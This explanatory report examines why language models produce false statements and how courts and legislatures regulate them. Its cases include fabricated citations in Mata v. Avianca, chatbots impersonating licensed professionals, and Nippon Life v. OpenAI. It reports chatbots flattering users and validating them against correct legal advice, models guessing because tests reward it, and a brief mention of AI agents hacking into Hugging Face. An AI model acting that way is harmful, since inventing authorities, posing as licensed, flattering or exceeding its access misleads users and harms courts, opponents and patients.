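# Reliability standards for language models in law, medicine, news and education

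## What language models get wrong, and the four kinds of rule proposed

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces new text by predicting what comes next. Lawyers, doctors, journalists and students now use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for work in which a false statement can do serious damage. The text reads as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. The proposed rules are of four kinds: prohibit the models for certain tasks, allow them if a responsible person checks the output, allow them once a measured error rate is low enough, or license them in stages, much as public bodies license people.

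The first prominent failure in court came in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee, and the airline argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions to the contrary and put the results into a filing, which a colleague signed without reading any of the cases. Six of the cases did not exist. Avianca's lawyers reported two weeks later that they could not find most of them, but Mata's lawyers admitted nothing for another two months. Schwartz had looked for one of the decisions and failed to find it, but he testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

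### Why the models produce false statements

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, developers adjust a language model until it predicts well how ordinary text continues. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. The model learns spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If the birthday appeared only once, in an obituary, the model has almost no information from which to predict it. It still has to continue a sentence that begins "she was born on", and any date looks right. By the paper's calculation, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

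The proof goes by way of an easier task, sorting an even mixture of valid and false statements. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if its probability is above a cut-off, and as false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then derive this bound:

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid answers divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the first correction is only 1/364, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So when the training text gives no basis for telling true from false, the model will often write falsehoods.

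This account doesn't easily explain why models have so freely invented book and article references. People mention published works repeatedly, so few of them should be one-off facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that models may make these errors because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. If they are right, invented citations are among the easier errors to fix, because databases of cases and articles already exist.

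In the second stage, post-training, developers correct the model's behavior and could teach it to say that it does not know, but the tests they use to compare models discourage this. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. In their 2026 paper, they compared Google's Gemini 3 Pro answering 4,326 short factual questions normally with the same model set to withhold an answer whenever two attempts disagreed. Wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so the more careful version scores lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

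Developers also train models on people's ratings, and raters prefer responses that agree with them, according to the review of causes in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). This may matter a good deal for anyone who asks a model to support their position. Schwartz began by telling ChatGPT to argue his side, then kept asking for more cases.

Researchers disagree about whether the rate of false statements can ever reach zero. The same review cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that the rate can reach zero because a model can abstain when uncertain. These positions are closer than they seem, because a system that must answer everything will sometimes be wrong, while one that may decline can avoid error but is less useful. A rule that allowed no false statements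 would in practice determine how often a model must decline.

### What retrieval repairs and what it leaves

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an open-book exam. A model that might otherwise give a realistic but wrong year for an obscure court decision can copy the year from the retrieved court record.

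When a model answers from retrieved documents, much depends on the search. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real case by a different judge and presented it as Wilgarten's, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. A harder problem in legal search is that a passage can closely match the question but come from the wrong state or decade. When a search finds nothing useful, the model may still guess. In early 2024, the leading legal tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those figures are now out of date, but the limitation remains. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes retrieval in medicine as a partial remedy that still lets false statements through.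 *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by commercial systems are invented.

### Four kinds of error

"Hallucination," the common word for these errors, is too broad. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive apparently used it only for invented authorities, while another used it for any plausible falsehood. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, which was true in the sense that its links led to real documents. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) divides medical hallucinations into seven categories. Four kinds of error are enough for judging rules, distinguished by the work it takes to find each one.

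Fabrication is output that cites or describes something that does not exist. Anyone with access to the right database can usually detect it in a minute, unless the fabrication has been added to the database. Castel attached one of the cases ChatGPT invented, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his order as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, both added its full text and took a few days to remove it.

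Misrepresentation is output that cites a real source but misstates its content. To catch it, a checker has to read the source and compare it with the output. Mata's lawyers had this problem too. Castel observed in a footnote that only one of the genuine authorities in their filing fully supported the point it was cited for, and one other partly supported it. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

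Even a careful reader can miss outdated information. In another test, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. It linked to a real case that was still good law but described the older, overruled decision. To catch this error, a checker must know what happened after the source appeared. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on health information, distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A displayed link often shows only that the source exists.

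Omissions are hard to detect because they leave nothing in the text to check. If a summary of a patient's record drops an allergy, a clinician can notice only by going back to the record, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Omissions are also common. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, found that models working alone had a mean omission rate of 38.5% and a mean hallucination rate of 33.6%. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a 2025 study of 100 visits, found that different types of error may cluster in different parts of a summary, which could tell a clinician where to look. Its reviewers judged the average error to have low potential for harm.

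### What an error rate counts

The meaning of an error rate depends on the unit of error, the thing being counted. Suppose that one citation in a hundred is wrong and that errors are independent. A brief with thirty citations then has a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong citation (1 − 0.99³⁰). A tool that produces a wrong citation in only one brief in a hundred is far more reliable, but a vendor could describe both tools as 99% accurate. If the unit is the patient, a hospital that treats 20,000 people a year at a 1% error rate makes an error in the care of 200 of them.

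An error rate per claim can't be converted into an error rate per response by arithmetic alone, because real errors cluster and differ in severity. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows both rates for the same test. OpenAI's o3 model got 12.7% of its claims wrong, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major false claim. For GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, the two rates were close, at 4.5% and 4.8%. For GPT-5.2, the news site Aigazine, reporting on a later OpenAI document, gives 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. That model would meet a 1% limit if it applied to claims but not if it applied to responses.

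The number of errors in even a single filing depends on how they are counted. Castel's order lists six decisions, generated by ChatGPT, that the lawyers admitted were fake. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions on such material, records the same matter as ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations. A count by document would record one bad filing. In medicine, published hallucination rates for summaries run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for such studies. That range is hard to interpret without knowing what each study counted. None of these totals or rates measures how serious the errors are. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a wrong acronym, which is less serious than a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry.

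### Four kinds of rule, and whom they bind

A **prohibition** bars AI output from a task or service, however accurate it is. It can apply to almost anyone. An editor may forbid reporters to publish machine-written copy, and a legislature may forbid companies to offer a chatbot as a lawyer or therapist. Many places already have laws against unauthorized practice, which means doing work reserved for licensed professionals, such as advising a client on a legal case, without a license. The main practical advantage of a prohibition is that nobody has to measure accuracy, but it also gives up whatever good an accurate system would have done.

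A **verification duty** permits the use of a language model but makes a named person responsible for checking the output and answerable if it is wrong. Castel applied a duty that is older than language models, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, whoever presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. The rule covers lawyers and self-represented litigants, and it normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its staff. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he sanctioned the lawyers and their firm, not the company behind ChatGPT. The protection a verification duty gives depends on the residual error, meaning the errors that remain after a person has checked.

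An **error-rate threshold** permits a system once its measured error rate is below a set figure. The rule has to bind the company that makes the system or the institution that deploys it, because a single lawyer or nurse cannot run hundreds of test questions and grade the answers. Outsiders may also struggle to test a system. Thomson Reuters refused three requests from Magesh and colleagues for access to its Westlaw research tool, and granted it only after they had published their first results. A threshold therefore needs both a right to test the system and an agreed unit for counting errors.

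**Licensing** means that a public body permits a system to perform defined tasks once it has been tested, and can withdraw that permission. A license binds the company that holds it, and the public body must keep monitoring the system's performance after approval. A license can also include the other kinds of rule. For example, it might set a threshold for entry, require a professional to check the early cases, and prohibit everything outside the approved list of tasks.

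Members of the public are the hardest group to reach with rules. UNC Law Library, using Charlotin's data, counted 1,058 American cases of improper AI use in court filings by the start of June 2026, and about 60% involved self-represented litigants. A rule that applied only to lawyers would therefore miss most of the known cases. The count also excludes cases where nobody noticed the improper use or no court wrote about it.

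### How the four fields differ

In law, medicine, news and education, people act on statements they cannot easily check, and each field had someone responsible for accuracy long before language models existed. The consequences of an error, and the chance that someone stops it, vary considerably between the fields.

| Field | Whom an error harms | Is the harm reversible? | Who is placed to catch it |
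|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The client, the opponent, the court | Often, by correction or appeal; a missed deadline may be final | The opponent, then the judge; for private advice, perhaps nobody |
| Medicine | The patient | Sometimes not at all | The treating clinician; nobody, if the patient asks a chatbot at home |
| News | Readers and the people in the story | In part; a correction may not reach everyone who read the original | An editor beforehand, readers and subjects afterwards |
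| Education | The student, who learns something false or gets an unfair mark | Usually, by reteaching or fresh marking | The teacher; a learner is badly placed to notice |

Litigation is unusual because the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes. Avianca's lawyers had every reason to look up Mata's cases, and they did so at their own client's expense. Some of the harms Castel listed fall on people outside the case, including the judges whose names appeared on invented opinions and later courts, where a litigant might pretend to doubt a genuine ruling. A patient who asks a chatbot a question has no opponent checking the answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that such users may lack database access, time, language skills or knowledge of the subject, and that they are left to check the answer only after they already have a convenient one.

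## Prohibition: barring AI from certain tasks and from advising the public

Supporters of prohibition need reasons that would still hold if models rarely made mistakes. They argue that some statements have value only because a particular person made them. They also argue that people who need advice usually cannot tell good advice from bad, that telling them they are talking to an AI does not solve this problem, and that nobody is held responsible when a chatbot's advice causes harm. Courts that ban AI from evidence rely on the first argument, and legislators who want to stop chatbots from advising the public rely on the others. Some newsrooms and schools also have bans, for a mixture of these reasons.

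### Evidence and filings in court

From February 2025, a practice note (SC Gen 23) from the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, barred the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits (sworn written statements of fact), witness statements and character references. The ban extended to rephrasing, so nobody could use AI to strengthen, dilute or embellish what a witness had written. Each document also had to include a declaration that AI had not generated its content. The ban did not cover software that only corrects spelling or transcribes speech.

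The reason is that a court wants to know what a witness remembers and how sure the witness is. Suppose a witness writes that a car was "going pretty fast, I think," and a model changes this to "the car was traveling at excessive speed." The new sentence may well be true, but it omits the witness's doubt, so the opposing lawyer no longer knows to ask about it. A model with a lower error rate would not solve this problem, because it would not have witnessed the event either.

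One objection to banning chatbots from generating or rephrasing testimony is that lawyers already draft many affidavits and tidy up what witnesses tell them. A witness who writes poorly, or in a second language, might use a chatbot to say more exactly what they remember. But a lawyer, unlike a chatbot, can face professional discipline for putting words in a witness's mouth. The objection is stronger against the ban on rephrasing than against the ban on generating testimony, because rephrasing is sometimes harmless and a court will rarely be able to detect it.

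The New South Wales court prohibited AI for testimony but allowed it in other documents under certain conditions. A party needed the court's permission, called leave, before using AI to draft any part of an expert report. A case-by-case decision makes sense here because experts give opinions and explain their reasoning, and many properly rely on software. The court allowed AI in written legal arguments if the author verified the citations and did not leave the checking to another AI tool.

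Two federal judges in Ohio, Michael Newman and Christopher Boyko, went further. Their standing orders, which apply to every case before them, barred lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI to prepare any filing, with penalties that could include dismissal of the case. This is harder to defend than a ban on AI-written testimony, because the quality of a legal argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. The main advantage is that the judge does not have to investigate whether somebody checked the output.

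Even that advantage depends on a clear definition of AI. The Ohio orders exempted information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, and from web search engines such as Google. All three have since added language models to their search products, including the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues found misstating the law. A lawyer could argue that the exemption covers Lexis+ AI, while a litigant who asked ChatGPT to fix a clumsy paragraph would violate the orders.

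### Why legislators want to keep chatbots out of the professions

People practiced law before licensing laws existed. An 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practice law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter the same right, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Other states restricted who could represent a litigant. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it for one of the parties. The court said the restriction protected litigants against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders."

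The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Someone who asks whether a chest pain is serious, or whether a signed release is binding, does not know the answer and may act on a wrong one. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. No court has yet established those facts. But his account shows why a verification duty cannot protect such users, because no professional is in the conversation to carry it out.

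Supporters also object to AI therapy because advice there depends on noticing what a client does not say. In the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, clinicians object that chatbots miss cues such as tone and eye contact. The head of a therapists' association adds that a chatbot may validate a client who needs to be challenged. That second concern has a plausible technical basis because, as discussed earlier in relation to training, raters prefer responses that agree with them.

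Supporters of a ban think a company gives users weak protection by telling them they are talking to a machine, since a single line on a screen competes with a long and persuasive conversation. The American Psychological Association warned federal regulators that chatbots "masquerading" as therapists, but programmed to reinforce a user's thinking, could drive vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. New York legislators used a 2025 press account of the warning to justify their bill (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). The warning is informed professional judgment, but it does not measure how many users a clear notice would protect.

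A therapist or lawyer can lose their license, and a client can sue them for malpractice. A chatbot has no license, but the company behind it has money and can be sued, as the pastor's case shows. If the concern about accountability is that nobody pays for the harm, a legislature could make companies pay for harmful advice and leave harmless advice alone. A ban needs the additional claim that paying afterwards is not enough, which is most convincing when the harm is a death.

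### New York's S7263

New York's Senate Bill S7263 was an attempt to apply these arguments to law and more than a dozen other professions, including medicine, nursing, psychology, engineering and architecture. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), the bill's sponsor compares a chatbot that invents a medical license to a person who poses as a doctor and makes a patient sick. The person would be criminally liable, and Gonzalez wants the same standard for chatbots.

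Most commentary describes the bill as Gonzalez introduced it in April 2025, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The version the Senate reprinted in May 2026 is much narrower.

| Clause | Original text, April 2025 | Amended text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | A "proprietor": any person, business, institution or government entity that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot | An "operator": a person or business that does so, including its affiliates and beneficial owners |
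| Who is exempt | Outside developers that license their technology to a proprietor | Outside developers that license their technology to an operator |
| What is barred | Any "substantive response, information, or advice," or action, that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave or took it | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional in a way that would be unlawful for a person |
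| Is a disclaimer a defense? | No | No |
| Users who get around the safeguards | No provision | The operator is not liable if the user did so intentionally |
| Who enforces it | Anyone harmed can sue for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was willful | The attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $15,000 a day |

**Proprietor.** If a hospital put a chatbot on its website using a model licensed from OpenAI, the hospital would be the proprietor and OpenAI would be exempt. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who also runs an AI company, criticizes this arrangement in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) because the developer usually has more control over the model's output. Roberts gives ChatGPT as an example of an exempt system, but this seems mistaken, since OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and so would be its proprietor. Several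 companies might each own, operate or deploy part of one chatbot, and Perkins Coie expects in *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* that liability will be difficult to divide between them.

**Substantive advice.** The original bill did not define "substantive," and Roberts argues that courts would have to guess where lawful information ends. The rest of the clause limits the word somewhat, because it forbade a response only if a person giving it would be practicing without a license. If a tenant asks how long she has to answer an eviction notice, a chatbot that quotes the statute is probably giving information that anyone may publish. A chatbot that reads her notice and tells her to file a particular defense by Friday is much closer to practicing law. Many possible answers fall between these two, and courts drew the existing line for human advisers.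 Perkins Coie doubts that their decisions will apply neatly to conversations with a machine.

The word "permit" caused a similar problem. Roberts points out that the original text left unclear whether a company would be liable for every forbidden answer or only for those it knew about or carelessly allowed. The distinction matters a good deal for language models because developers cannot list in advance everything a model might write.

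**Disclaimers.** Under the original text, a company could not escape liability just by telling users that the chatbot was not human. The same reasoning applies to people, since admitting that you have no license does not make it legal to perform surgery without one. Roberts objects that the bill's title is about impersonation, and a chatbot that openly denies being a lawyer is not impersonating one. He is right that the title and the clause did not match, but a ban on unlicensed advice would achieve little if a company could avoid it with one sentence of small print.

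Both versions also require companies to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, in text at least as large as any other text on the website. A New York State Bar Association committee called this size requirement impracticable in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026), but the amended bill keeps it.

The original bill relied on private lawsuits, and a plaintiff could recover only actual damages unless the violation was willful. Although the bill prohibited accurate and inaccurate advice alike, a company would usually have paid only for advice that hurt someone, which in practice is close to a rule of liability for bad advice. The effect could still resemble a ban, since a company cannot tell beforehand which answers will be wrong. Perkins Coie expects that some companies would filter or abandon legal and health chatbots. Yolin doubts that the bill would do much to curb unlicensed practice,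 but notes that it would have let people sue without making state regulators the main gatekeepers.

The amendment removed most of these difficulties by giving up most of the ban. The new text would prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a doctor, even if all its medical advice were right, but would probably let it give detailed medical advice, even wrong advice, if it said plainly that it was not a doctor. The text presumes that every operator knows a chatbot cannot lawfully practice a profession, so ignorance of the law would be no excuse. But the attorney general would apparently still have to show that the company knew about the impersonation. The amended bill comes close to the narrow law against false claims of licensure that Roberts had proposed two months earlier.

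The Bar Association committee supported the bill but recommended dealing with one profession at a time, beginning where public health, safety or constitutional rights are most at stake. It reasoned that a rule for so many fields might discourage legitimate uses. The amended bill instead keeps the long list of professions and narrows the conduct it prohibits.

Neither version has become law. The Senate sent the amended bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, 2026, four days after the Assembly moved its own version to a final reading, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). The Senate bill had also reached the Rules Committee in June 2025 but went back to its original committee the following January. The legislature's two-year session ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass by then.

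### Bans on AI therapy

States have had more success with prohibitions in mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The Illinois and Nevada laws, both passed in 2025, set the limits of the ban in two different ways.

Illinois prohibits anyone from providing or advertising therapy, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

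Nevada law bars companies from offering an AI system specifically programmed to provide mental health care, and from claiming that a system can provide it. The law also restricts how schools use AI for the work of counselors and psychologists. Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots the same year, but it relies largely on disclosure and privacy rules, which may be why Ruder does not count it.

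Rules aimed at therapy products may miss much of the activity that worries their supporters. Padilla's office cites a report that therapy and companionship are among the most popular uses of ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. A person can describe a panic attack to ChatGPT without OpenAI having advertised it as a therapist. To cover that conversation, a legislature would have to define therapy by the content of the exchange rather than by how the product is marketed, and would then face the same trouble New York did with "substantive" advice. A kind response to someone who is grieving isn't obviously therapy, and most people would not want a law to forbid it.

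California's SB 903 would have barred companies from offering or advertising therapy by companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing personal conversation. Licensed therapists could have used AI for limited support, but the AI could not have interacted independently with clients, detected their emotions or produced treatment plans without professional review. Therapists would also have needed a client's consent before using AI to record or transcribe a session.

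The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The California Hospital Association's *2026 senate appropriations committee suspense file outcomes* (2026) records that the hospitals opposed it unless it was amended. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026.

Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that Newsom objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement that a professional directly approve routine screening results. Under the bill, software could score a mental health questionnaire, but a professional had to interpret the result. Some common questionnaires are scored by adding up the patient's answers and sorting the total into bands, so a clinician who approves hundreds of these results may contribute very little. But a clinician's judgment matters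 when a patient is hiding how they feel, because a low score can then be misleading.

Newsom vetoed SB 903 but signed a separate bill, AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians. It also requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgment when software informs care. California therefore has a general prohibition but not SB 903's detailed list of what AI may and may not do in therapy.

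### Using existing law: Pennsylvania and *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A state may not need a new statute to act against a chatbot that falsely claims to be licensed. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk with invented characters, alleging that a chatbot on its service had posed as a licensed medical professional. A false claim to hold a license is the easiest kind of violation to prove because, as with an invented court case, anyone can check it, in this case by looking up the name or number in a public register. Proving that a chatbot practiced medicine without claiming a license is much harder.

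In *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation*, a case in federal court in Illinois, Nippon alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. The lawyer told her she couldn't because she had signed a release. She then uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she had been "gaslit," meaning manipulated into doubting her own judgment. According to Nippon, ChatGPT answered that she had.

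Dela Torre dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to file a motion to reopen the case. Nippon alleges that she eventually brought two lawsuits, with more than 60 filings and a subpoena, all written by ChatGPT. It says these documents included a fabricated citation and unsupported accusations against one of its lawyers.

If the allegations are true, they support the argument that users cannot tell good advice from bad, because Dela Torre had correct advice from a licensed lawyer and preferred the chatbot's answer. They also show that bad advice can harm people other than the user. Nippon had to respond to the filings, and a disclaimer to Dela Torre would not have helped it.

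Nippon claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, aided Dela Torre's abuse of the legal process, and practiced law without a license. Kalish explains that people may represent themselves, but that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Nippon wants the court to treat OpenAI as it would treat that friend.

Nippon's choice of statute makes its claim harder to win. Illinois has a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services, which Kalish considers the obvious fit. Nippon instead relied on the Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and bars unlicensed persons from practicing law. If Nippon loses on this claim, the reason may be specific to that act, and a later plaintiff could still sue under the 1917 law.

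OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that "advances access to justice," and that a program which predicts words from patterns cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's claims require. Kalish accuses the company of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal work while denying that the system knows anything. But these positions can be consistent, since a legal handbook also helps people who represent themselves and has no intentions. The more serious weakness is that the arguments Kalish quotes about knowledge and intent concern interference and aiding abuse, so they do not settle whether OpenAI provided legal services without a license.

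Nippon answers that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argues that a company is responsible for its product under ordinary product liability law, and that OpenAI showed its own intent in how it trained the model. It also alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. If Nippon can prove this, the court would no longer have to decide what a language model can know.

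Nippon has also tried to show that AI systems act with something like intent. It cited legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and form strategies without human correction, which the law usually treats as signs of intent. OpenAI replied that persistence is not enough and that the question is whether the system desired the outcome. Nippon then pointed to OpenAI's own report on AI agents that hacked into the company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI called the agents "hyperfocused" on their goal and described what the model knew. But the report may not help Nippon much, because agents that pursue a goal through many steps behave differently from a chatbot that agrees with an upset user.

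The case was still pending when Kalish wrote in October 2026. A ruling on the unauthorized-practice claim would matter beyond Illinois because this is among the first cases about whether a company practices law when its chatbot writes a brief. A ruling for Nippon on the other claims alone would hold OpenAI liable for helping with an abusive lawsuit but leave companies free to offer legal help in general.

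### Free speech, access and competition

Roberts expected the original S7263 to face serious free-speech challenges under the First Amendment. A law against giving advice restricts speech, but American courts have allowed some such laws. *Upsolve v. James* (2025) concerned a nonprofit that wanted to train nonlawyers to give free advice on debt-collection suits. A federal appeals court accepted that New York's unauthorized-practice law restricted their speech, but held that the state had to justify the law only under an intermediate standard, not the strictest one.

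Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does. The free-speech objection is weakest against laws on impersonation, because states have long punished people who falsely claim professional licenses. It is stronger against a ban on "information," because that word covers much of what legal and medical publishers print.

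The most serious objection is that bans take help away from people whose only alternative to a chatbot may be a friend, a web search or nothing. Roberts argues that the burden would fall hardest on self-represented litigants, and many of them already use these tools. Kalish cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in more than 18% of filings by such litigants. Padilla's office itself reports that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers.

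Supporters can reply that bad advice is sometimes worse than none, as it was for Dela Torre if Nippon's account is right. But she had a lawyer, and many litigants do not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) links the spread of AI tools in mental health to an overburdened care system, and notes that some chatbots that claim to give therapeutic advice have led to tragic outcomes. Neither point shows how many people these tools have helped or harmed. A ban is easiest to justify where one mistake can kill and the legislature also pays for human care. As its sponsor described it, SB 903 would have limited what chatbots could do but would not have added therapists.

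Critics also suspect professions of protecting their income. Kalish's history gives this view some support. The early licensing laws targeted unlicensed representatives in court, but by the late 1800s lawyers faced competition from corporations that did legal work without them, and in 1917 Illinois banned the practice. More recently, the sponsors of SB 903 included a health workers' union and associations of psychologists and family therapists, whose members could all lose work to chatbots. Roberts called the original S7263 a potential windfall for lawyers.

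The critics have financial interests too. Roberts runs an AI company, and OpenAI cites access to justice while defending itself against a lawsuit. A group's financial interest is a reason to ask what evidence would change its mind, but it does not make the group's argument wrong, and therapists are well placed to know how therapy fails. If a profession's concern is competence, it should be willing to allow a chatbot that performs as well as its own members, but neither version of S7263 makes an exception for such a chatbot.

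## The duty to verify in court: sanctions for fabricated citations

American courts have mostly left lawyers free to use language models and punished those who file the output without checking it. Supporters argue that courts need no new rule about AI, because lawyers already vouch for a filing when they sign it. Castel took this view in *Mata*, writing that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. A speaker at an Ohio Board of Professional Conduct (2025) seminar called the profession's model ethics rules "largely adequate" for dealing with AI misuse.

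The duty to verify also applies whatever tool a lawyer uses. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that in *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, punished two lawyers for fake citations without finding that AI had produced them. Judge John Bush adopted a California court's rule that no filing should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified." Judges can apply this rule without defining AI, which was a serious difficulty with the Ohio bans.

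The main weakness of sanctions is that they come after the mistake has harmed other people. The Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition over false citations in June 2026, and Chief Justice Meagan Flynn said that time spent on fabricated arguments "comes at the expense of other cases," according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026). The duty to verify prevents that harm only if it makes lawyers check their citations before they file.

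### From signature to penalty

In federal trial courts, the process starts with Rule 11, which treats presenting a filing as certifying that its arguments have a basis in law. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla explains how the rule applies to invented cases. A fake opinion is not existing law, and a lawyer cannot know whether a case supports an argument without reading it. Lawyers must therefore at least read every authority they cite.

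A judge who suspects a violation issues an order to show cause, which tells the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. The order must describe the specific conduct and give the lawyer time to respond. In *Whiting*, the court asked who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. It also demanded a Westlaw or LexisNexis copy of every cited authority. The order protects lawyers by giving them a chance to offer an innocent explanation or admit the violation.

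The judge must then decide how much the lawyer was at fault, and the standard varies. An opponent who wants Rule 11 sanctions must normally give the lawyer the motion 21 days before filing it, so that the lawyer can withdraw the challenged filing. A judge who acts without a motion offers no such chance, so federal courts in New York require bad faith in that situation. Bad faith includes "conscious avoidance," which means knowing that something is probably true and choosing not to confirm it. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases and files a chatbot's citations without reading the cases can act in bad faith without intending to deceive anyone.

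Other courts require less for sanctions. Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer representing herself in a suit against Frontier Airlines, filed an appeal brief citing seven cases that ChatGPT had invented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit asked only whether she had acted recklessly, and decided that she had because she had not checked the citations at all. The court relied on Rule 38 of the appellate rules, which covers frivolous appeals.

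Rule 38 allows an appeals court to award only damages, legal fees and costs. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit imposed fines as well by using its inherent authority, the power a court has to protect its own proceedings without any statute. The court had to find bad faith to use that authority.

Rule 11 limits a penalty to what will deter the lawyer, and others in the same position, from similar conduct. Judges can still choose from a wide range of penalties and often combine several. Some of the heavier examples below come from UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, a review of federal cases from early 2026.

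| Penalty | Example |
|---|---|
| Public reprimand | Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer, in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) |
| Fine | $1,000 for Amarsingh |
| Opponent's legal fees | More than $55,000 in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* |
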